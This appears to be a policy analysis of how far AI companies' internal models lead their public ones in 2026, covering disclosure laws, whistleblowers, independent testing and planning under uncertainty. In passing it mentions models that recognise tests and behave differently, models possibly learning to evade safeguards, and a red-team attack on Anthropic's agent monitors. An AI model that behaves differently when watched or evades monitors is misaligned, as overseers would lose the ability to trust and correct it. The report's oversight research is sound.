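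The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a company's code, training data and weights. But the bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as letting the model out of the developer's custody. A company that refused to cooperate could therefore keep using the model internally.

### Quarterly reports on models that change weekly

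Product rules are usually designed for a company that finishes something, has it checked and then sells it. An internal model may never be finished, because its developer can fine-tune it every day, connect it to new tools or make several versions for different jobs. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and modifies throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change seemed worth reporting.

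At the recent pace of progress, AI capabilities can change a lot in three months. Anthropic's scores on its internal capability index have been rising by about 29 points a year, or about seven a quarter, which is more than the gap in October between Model 4, its best private model, and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic finished three private models between July and October, so one quarterly summary might have to cover two or three of them.

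To solve this, the EU's Code requires companies to reassess a model when its capabilities change materially, for example because it has access to more tools. But the company decides what is material. Suppose it reassesses a model only when a single update raises the model's score by at least two points. If each weekly update adds half a point, the model will gain 6.5 points in 13 weeks without being reassessed. The company could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one it assessed instead of with the previous week's version, which would lead to a new assessment every four weeks.

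### Taking the company's word

Regulators can learn about a model from customers, researchers and competitors when a company sells it, but not when the company keeps it internal. Kwon and Casper point out that this makes the Senate bill circular, because officials could demand a company's code and weights but would first have to know that the company had a model worth asking about.

New York's register lists large developers, but not the models they use internally. New York and California both ask companies for summaries of their assessments, but not for the underlying test results. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to manage their risks while giving public bodies the power to check what they say. But the law relies much more on trust than on checks, and does not let the Office of Emergency Services inspect a model,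 question staff or demand the data behind a summary.

The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, because their reports form a written record that officials can later check. This should discourage outright lies more than accurate but incomplete wording, such as Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2".

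Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators to share confidential reports between states. Officials could then catch some inconsistencies, such as a company describing the same model differently to California and New York, and ask the company to explain them.

### What companies could disclose

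The laws say little about what a useful report on private models should contain. Charnock and colleagues propose questions in four categories, and consider how the answers could help outsiders or harm the company:

| Category | Example question | Benefit of an answer | Risk of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How do private models score on tests of AI research? | Outsiders can spot sudden jumps in ability | Competitors learn about a new model early and may speed up their own work |
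| Usage | What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review? | Outsiders can judge how far a model's mistake could spread | The company reveals its working methods or weak oversight |
| Safety mitigations | Has the company tested whether the model can fool its monitors? | Experts can find weaknesses before they cause harm | Attackers, or the model itself, may learn how to avoid the safeguards |
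| Governance | Who can use the private models? | Outsiders can assess the danger of misuse by staff | The company may avoid examining its own procedures for fear of what it would have to report |

Two other questions on the list would be particularly useful for estimating capabilities. The first is whether a private model belongs to the same family as a public one. If it does, outsiders can start from the public model's scores. The second is what share of the company's internal AI computing runs on private models. If staff have free access to both public and private models and use the private ones for most of their work, they probably find them considerably better.

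Charnock and colleagues recommend a report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. If companies will answer only four questions, the researchers would ask which worrying behaviours the company monitors, how its private models differ in ability from its public ones, which safeguards it uses and how much of the training process people review. Only the second is directly about capability. The list does not include benchmark scores, and the researchers acknowledge that the tests they had in mind may soon be too easy for the best models.

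### Competition, security and the proposed answers

Companies have reasonable reasons to keep some of this private. A competitor that learned how a company divides its computing power could infer which methods the company considers promising. A description of the company's monitoring could help a thief. Even a confidential report creates another copy that someone could steal or leak. TechNet and other industry groups opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it, according to a California Assembly analysis.

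The simplest way to protect commercial secrets is to publish a short summary and give the details only to regulators. Kwon and Casper note that governments already do this in banking, nuclear power and medicine. Drug companies, for example, give American regulators detailed plans and results while trials are still running. But researchers and the public would then have to trust officials who may lack the time or expertise to question what they receive.

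Charnock and colleagues also suggest publishing some facts after a short delay. The delay protects a company's head start, but the information can quickly become useless for estimating what the company has now. In October 2026, Model 4 was about 1.7 months of progress ahead of the strongest public Claude model. By the time a report on it came out three months later, the company might well be selling something better.

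Companies could also publish relative figures. A company could announce that it had used 1.6 times as much computing power for internal AI as in the previous quarter, which would show outsiders the growth but not the amounts. Anonymised totals hide each company's figure less well when only a few companies report. If three report, two of them can share their figures with each other and subtract both from the total to find the third's.

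Outside auditors could check the details without publishing them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to another analysis from the California Assembly, but the final law omits this requirement. California has since passed two laws that set standards for independent verifiers and auditors of AI systems. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced a November 2026 state report that recommended requiring independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. A proposed second version of New York's law would also require independent audits, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

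*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that regulation should start with required transparency rather than stricter rules, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

### Whistleblowers

Officials cannot easily detect a false or incomplete report, so they may depend on an employee to disclose the problem. SB 53 forbids companies from punishing certain employees who disclose a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who makes a report through it. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

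These rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened protections that critics wanted. New York's law has no equivalent rules, according to Kwon and Casper.

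The law also protects disclosures only to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, not to journalists or independent evaluators. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. These provisions would probably not protect such conversations, even for someone who works on safety. They also do not protect an employee who only wants the public to know that a private model is unusually capable.

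### What testers can learn in a few days

Independent testers can check some of a company's claims directly, but they depend on the company for access. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), several testers said that some of them now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. They also said they often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and reached its usage limit before finishing a thorough evaluation.

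These limits matter most when a tester finds nothing. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the tester did not try often enough. If a model fails a task 30 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because a model with that rate would fail every attempt about 5% of the time (0.905³⁰). After 300 failures in a row, that maximum falls to about 1%. A company that runs its model thousands of times a day could regularly see an ability that a hurried tester missed.

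Good tests are also becoming expensive. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, considered building a test from serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive told Axios that one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with 20 of them could cost up to $2 million. Some models can also recognise a test and may behave differently outside it, a problem that more money would not solve.

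Testers also have a reason to avoid offending the companies. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". Testers who want to be invited back may ask for less or soften their criticism, though this does not mean that they hide what they find.

Longer access can produce much better evidence. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. They also report that METR has assessed the risks of internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, with access to each company's strongest internal models. Companies could still refuse later requests for access.

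### Prospectuses and subpoenas

Laws not written for AI can also force companies to disclose information. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must give investors a document describing the main risks, and they can sue if it misleads them. In the document for its share sale, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold in its safety policy for a dramatic acceleration of AI research.

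The wording is vague, and lawyers have good reason to list any risk that might occur, so a reader who saw only this sentence could not tell whether Anthropic expected to reach the threshold within weeks or was just being cautious. The sentence is more informative when read with the August risk report, because the wording for investors was closer to the private version of that report than to the public one.

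Prospectuses cover only companies that sell shares to the public, and only matters that could affect the value of the shares. A private model might be dangerous without changing the company's expected profits, so a prospectus might not mention it.

Congress could demand much more with a subpoena, which would legally compel a company to produce documents. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He wants legislators to see METR's full assessment and whatever else the company knows about the acceleration. Because the published version marks its redactions, a committee would know which document to request and roughly what was missing from it. Officials otherwise struggle to know what to request when they do not know what a company has.

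A subpoena could also obtain the loss curves, forecasts and staff messages that no law requires a company to report. But these would describe the company at only one point in time, and its models change every month. Legislators would need experts to interpret the material and would have to keep it from competitors, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions. If Congress questioned only Anthropic, which had given METR access, other companies might conclude that inviting outside evaluators was a mistake.

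## Combining the evidence and weighing the two errors

In December 2026, an official estimating how far ahead private models were could draw on past release dates, one company's internal scores, proofs by unreleased models and anonymous interviews. These measure different things, and some come from the same source. The official would therefore need a way to combine them and to decide how cautious to be about the remaining uncertainty.

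### Building one estimate

The first step is to define the quantity being estimated. "Private capability" can mean the score of a company's best model, what its staff can do with that model and the company's computers, or how much the model speeds up research. The example below estimates the public-internal gap at a leading company in late 2026, measured in months of progress on well-specified tasks.

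OpenAI's known release delays ran from six to ten months, and competition has probably shortened them since, so five months is a reasonable but very uncertain first guess for the gap. The gap could easily be several times longer but cannot be much below zero, so a lognormal distribution suits it better than an ordinary bell curve. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve. If that curve has a standard deviation, or spread, of 1, there is about a two-thirds chance that the true gap is between 1.8 and 14 months.

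Internal measurements suggest a shorter gap. In October, Anthropic's Model 4 was 4.1 points ahead of the strongest public Claude model, or about 1.7 months at the company's recent pace. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by eight points, or four months. At that rate, 4.1 points would be about two months, although the two indices use different scales. This evidence should also have a spread of about 1, because it covers one company at one moment and relies on tests where the best models were already close to the maximum score.

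If the two estimates are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the best combination is the average of their logarithms, which is the same as the geometric mean:

√(5 × 1.7) ≈ 2.9 months, with a spread of 1/√2 ≈ 0.7

The combined estimate therefore has a median of about 3 months and a 90% range from about 1 to 9.5 months. The range should be wider if the errors are related.

Results from private models set lower bounds on the gap. One of the manuscripts that OpenAI published in October was 18 days old. If no public model could have produced it, the gap at that time was at least 0.6 months. The combined estimate already gives gaps shorter than that a probability of only 1%, so ruling them out hardly moves the median. If outsiders could show that the gap was at least two months, they would rule out 28% of the distribution and the median would rise to 3.9 months. The proof of the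 Riemann hypothesis is far more impressive than the manuscript, but it is little help in estimating the gap, because nobody knows how soon a public model will be able to do the same.

The last step is to avoid counting the same evidence twice. METR's (2026) pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR ran only a few tests of its own. Its summary therefore adds only a little independent evidence to Anthropic's own account of the model.

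The October scores have the same problem. METR published them, 新智元 reported them and dprkay redrew them, but they all come from Anthropic. Treating them as three independent measurements would change the combined median from 2.9 months to 2.2 and reduce the spread from 0.7 to 0.5, making the estimate look more precise without any new evidence.

### A gap of weeks and "far more powerful" models

Most of the evidence agrees that private models are ahead of public ones and that progress sped up in 2026. Buck's 2.5 months is also close to the combined figure, but it measures something else. The clearest conflict is between Anthropic's index, on which the gap was about seven weeks in October, and the Axios sources, who said in November that the unreleased models were "far more powerful". There are several ways both could be right.

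The sources may have been talking about a model newer than Model 4. At 29 points a year, a model finished one or two months after Model 4 would be 6.5 to 8.9 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, or 2.7 to 3.7 months of progress. That would explain part of the difference, but a model on the trend line would still not be years ahead.

A small gap on the index can also look large on very hard problems. Suppose a set of problems has a difficulty of 200 and the same slope as ARC-AGI (0.21). The index formula gives Opus 5.5 a success rate of 0.47% and Model 4 a rate of 1.11%, or about 19 and 44 solutions on 4,000 problems. A mathematician who watched Model 4 solve more than twice as many open problems could honestly call it far more powerful, while a programmer who used it for routine work might barely notice the change. The formula may be unreliable so far from the scores used to fit it. But under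 the formula, a gap of 4.1 points at this slope can produce at most about 2.4 times as many solutions, so a larger difference would need another explanation.

Computing power could supply one. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computation as ordinary customers do. This is plausible for heavy users. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026. Over 21 working days that is $157,500, nearly 8,000 times the price of a $20 monthly subscription. Subscribers may get more than $20 worth of tokens, so the real ratio is probably smaller. If staff are describing what a model does with a budget like this, their accounts reflect what the company can do, while the index may show only a small difference between the models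 themselves.

The sources may also have been thinking about danger as much as ability, since a slightly more capable model can be much harder to control. Mills also gave a rough upper limit in the article, writing that internal models did not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

Other internal data suggest that the index exaggerates what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from capability scores with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. For tasks the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. An extrapolated horizon of 100 hours would correspond to about three hours of real work at OpenAI.

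If every model's horizon were too long by the same factor, the number of months between two models would not change. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, so a month of progress on the index may have corresponded to less than a month of progress in messy, real research.

The index, the interviews and the internal task data probably describe partly different quantities. The Axios interviews are a reason to allow for a larger gap than the index suggests, but they contain no number that could replace the median. Companies could settle much of the question by giving a public and a private model the same hard problems and the same computing budget. If the public model did nearly as well, the staff's advantage would come mostly from a larger computing budget.

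### Why the best planning figure may not be the most likely one

In the combined distribution, the most likely gap is 1.8 months, the median is 3 and the average is 3.8. Which figure someone should plan for depends on how bad it would be to overestimate or underestimate the gap, so even a perfect summary of the evidence is not enough to choose one.

Suppose each month by which a plan underestimates the gap costs c, and each month by which it overestimates the gap costs d. Now raise the planning figure slightly. If the true gap is above the figure, this saves c per month. If the true gap is below it, this adds d per month. Raising the figure is worthwhile until the two effects balance. Where F is the probability that the true gap is below the planning figure, this happens when

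c × (1 − F) = d × F, so F = c / (c + d)

The best planning figure is the one that the true gap has a probability of c/(c + d) of falling below, known as the c/(c + d) quantile. If underestimates cost three times as much as overestimates, this is the 75% quantile. On a standard bell curve, that point is 0.674 standard deviations above the middle, so for a median of 3 months and a spread of 0.7 the figure is

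3 × e^(0.7 × 0.674) ≈ 4.8 months

Other costs lead to other figures:

| Cost of a month too low, compared with a month too high | Quantile | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|
| One third as much | 25% | 1.9 months |
| The same | 50% | 3.0 months |
| 3 times as much | 75% | 4.8 months |
| 9 times as much | 90% | 7.4 months |

Two people can therefore accept the same evidence and sensibly plan for different gaps. Someone who maintains a hospital's computer network might plan for 7.4 months, because a late defence would do serious harm. An investor who mainly fears paying too much for hidden progress might plan for 1.9 months.

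The planning figure also rises with uncertainty when underestimates do more harm than overestimates. With the same 3-to-1 ratio of harm, a spread of 1 would raise it from 4.8 to 5.9 months, although the median would still be 3.

Analysts should report the whole distribution and let each reader decide how much weight to give each error. If an analyst's best estimate of 4.8 months already includes a safety margin, and a minister takes it for the median and adds the same proportional margin again, the government will plan for 7.7 months. A third person doing the same could raise the figure to more than a year. Such padding can produce something like the missile gap even if everyone is only trying to be careful.

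The rule assumes that each additional month of error does the same harm, which is rarely quite true. An organisation that patches its systems a week after an attack may suffer almost as much as one that takes a month. If large underestimates are disproportionately harmful, the planning figure should be higher still.

### What it costs to guess too low

The most direct harm from underestimating AI capabilities is that defences come late, and defenders may have little time. Firefox's developers, for example, publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, so an attacker can study the fix to learn about the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. A developer who thought only expert attackers could do this quickly might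 have considered the delay before the update harmless.

Rules arrive late for a similar reason. Suppose lawmakers want a law in place before AI reaches a level that would take 14.4 months to reach at the old pace. If they expect progress to be 1.2 times as fast, as some informed outsiders did for 2026, they will think they have a year. If it is twice as fast, which METR considered most likely for Anthropic, they have just over seven months.

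Buck and Anders warn that when progress is very fast, companies and governments may make irreversible decisions about safety before consulting the public. They add that a two-month delay could make much of an outside researcher's work irrelevant. By the time outsiders find a way to monitor one model, the company may be using another model that the method doesn't work on.

### What it costs to guess too high

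Overestimates can start races. If a company believes that a rival has a secret lead, it may shorten its safety tests to catch up. The rival sees the faster releases, concludes that it is falling behind, and shortens its own tests. This can happen even if neither company has a real lead, just as Americans responded to a large Soviet missile force that did not exist.

Overestimates can also waste money and lawmakers' time. Investors who wrongly believe a company is hiding a model several years ahead may pay for profits that never come, and data centres built for that model would be hard to use as profitably for anything else. A legislature that expects fully automated research within weeks might spend a session on it and neglect an existing problem such as the Firefox attacks.

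People who hear failed predictions may later ignore a correct warning. In November 2026, 新智元 told its readers that at Anthropic's pace, superintelligence would arrive in four months, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. METR's assessment contained no claim that definite, but if March 2027 passes without superintelligence, some readers may still trust METR's next finding less. The failure to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq similarly damaged the credibility of later intelligence claims.

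It is hard to say which error is generally worse. Underestimates seem worse for security, because a defence may be useless if it comes too late but still works if it comes early. The balance is less clear for investment, and overestimates could be more dangerous in a tense rivalry between governments. The 3 to 1 ratio is therefore only an example.

### Does adoption matter more than capability?

Some researchers think this question receives too much attention. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the models' capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a longer case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet.

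Kapoor and colleagues give medicine as one example. A private model might find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. If a new drug takes five years to reach patients, learning about the model three months late changes the schedule by at most 5%. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials can become faster without becoming less safe, a question that does not depend on what any company is hiding.

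The usual reply is that a company can use a model for its own research without waiting for the public to adopt it. Davidson describes a three-stage loop in which a more capable model supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces a still more capable model. Hospitals, schools and customers take no part in this loop. The people who have to change their habits are AI researchers, who are unusually willing to do so.

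The loop's strength depends on its weakest stage. Davidson thinks METR's findings show that the first stage, from better models to more research labour, is much stronger than he had believed. He changed his view of the second only slightly, since computing power may still run short there. Some new methods may also work only in very large training runs, which faster thinking cannot replace. On the third stage, he notes that progress in late 2025 probably came partly from causes other than AI, which suggests that research effort was paying off a little better than expected. He concludes that the loop could accelerate or fade.

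Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of AI-automated research seriously but doubt that current tests measure it well. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on such tasks. In their first experiments with open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. Naam's comparison supports their doubts.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether a company can keep improving its models through work that is easy to check, such as making code faster or tuning a training run. METR's finding of a doubled pace does not resolve this because it covers only well-specified tasks. If better models require original ideas that AI cannot yet produce, people still limit the pace of progress inside the companies as well as outside them.

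Adoption seems to be the stronger limit on most economic and medical effects. It limits AI research and cyberattacks much less, since an attacker needs no regulator's approval and can try a new model on the day it comes out. For these two uses, an error of a few months in estimating a private model's capabilities can matter a great deal.

### Policies that work under either error

Governments and companies can reduce their dependence on the estimate by choosing policies that remain useful if it is wrong. The table compares three such policies with two that depend heavily on a correct guess:

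| Policy | If private models are stronger than expected | If they are weaker than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds tied to internal use | The duties begin sooner | The duties begin later |
| Defensive preparation | Fewer systems are exposed | The work is finished early but still fixes known flaws |
| Paying for better information | Officials learn that they must hurry | Officials avoid unnecessary measures |
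| Rules that start on a fixed date | The rules come too late | Companies bear the cost too early |
| A crash programme to match a rival | It may close a real gap | It starts a race against a lead that does not exist |

A threshold tied to internal use takes effect when a company's own model reaches some level, so nobody has to predict the date. Companies still have to decide whether they have reached it, and this decision is uncertain too. Suppose p is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Waiting costs c if it has, and acting costs d if it has not, so a company should act when

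p × c > (1 − p) × d, which means p > d / (c + d)

If failing to act in time is three times as bad as acting too early, an outsider should act once the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 25%. Anthropic's private estimate of its acceleration in August was just below the threshold of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the probability that it had crossed the threshold was below one half, but it could easily have been above a quarter. Under this rule, "not yet by a factor of 2" would not have been a sufficient reason to wait.

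A limit based on loss alone would miss the gains from reinforcement learning that Kaplan described. Using several measurements avoids this problem but produces more false alarms. If each of three independent measurements has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 27% (1 − 0.9³). This may be acceptable if the first alarm leads only to closer testing, but not if it stops all research.

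Public and open models already justify much of the defensive preparation. Delivering browser updates faster, for example, would protect users against GLM 5.3 even if no company had a private model. Preparation also has a rough deadline. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If a private model can do something that no public one can, and the company releases an equally strong model after three months, anyone able to run an open model may have the same ability in about nine or ten months.

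Some people Axios interviewed would prefer that companies keep their strongest models private and offer the public only finished products based on them. This could delay the spread of dangerous abilities, but Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want to make society's ability to withstand and recover from harm central to AI policy. Defenders who prepare for wide availability lose little if companies do contain their best models, while those who count on containment could lose much more if it fails.

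Better information reduces both errors, and the quantile rule shows roughly how much it helps. If each month of overestimating the gap counts as a loss of 1 and each month of underestimating it as a loss of 3, then with a median of 3 months and a spread of 0.7, planning for the median has an expected loss of 4.8. Planning for the best figure, 4.8 months, reduces the expected loss to 4.0. Evidence that halved the spread to 0.35 would reduce it to about 1.9 on average, allowing for the chance that the evidence would also move the median up or down. That further reduction of about 2.1 is more than twice the 0.8 gained by switching from the median to the best figure.

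METR's assessment of Anthropic took only about half a year of one person's work. A government could pay for the same measurements at every leading company each quarter, and for tests that give public and private models equal computing budgets. Employee surveys would probably narrow the estimate less, because METR has found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to them.
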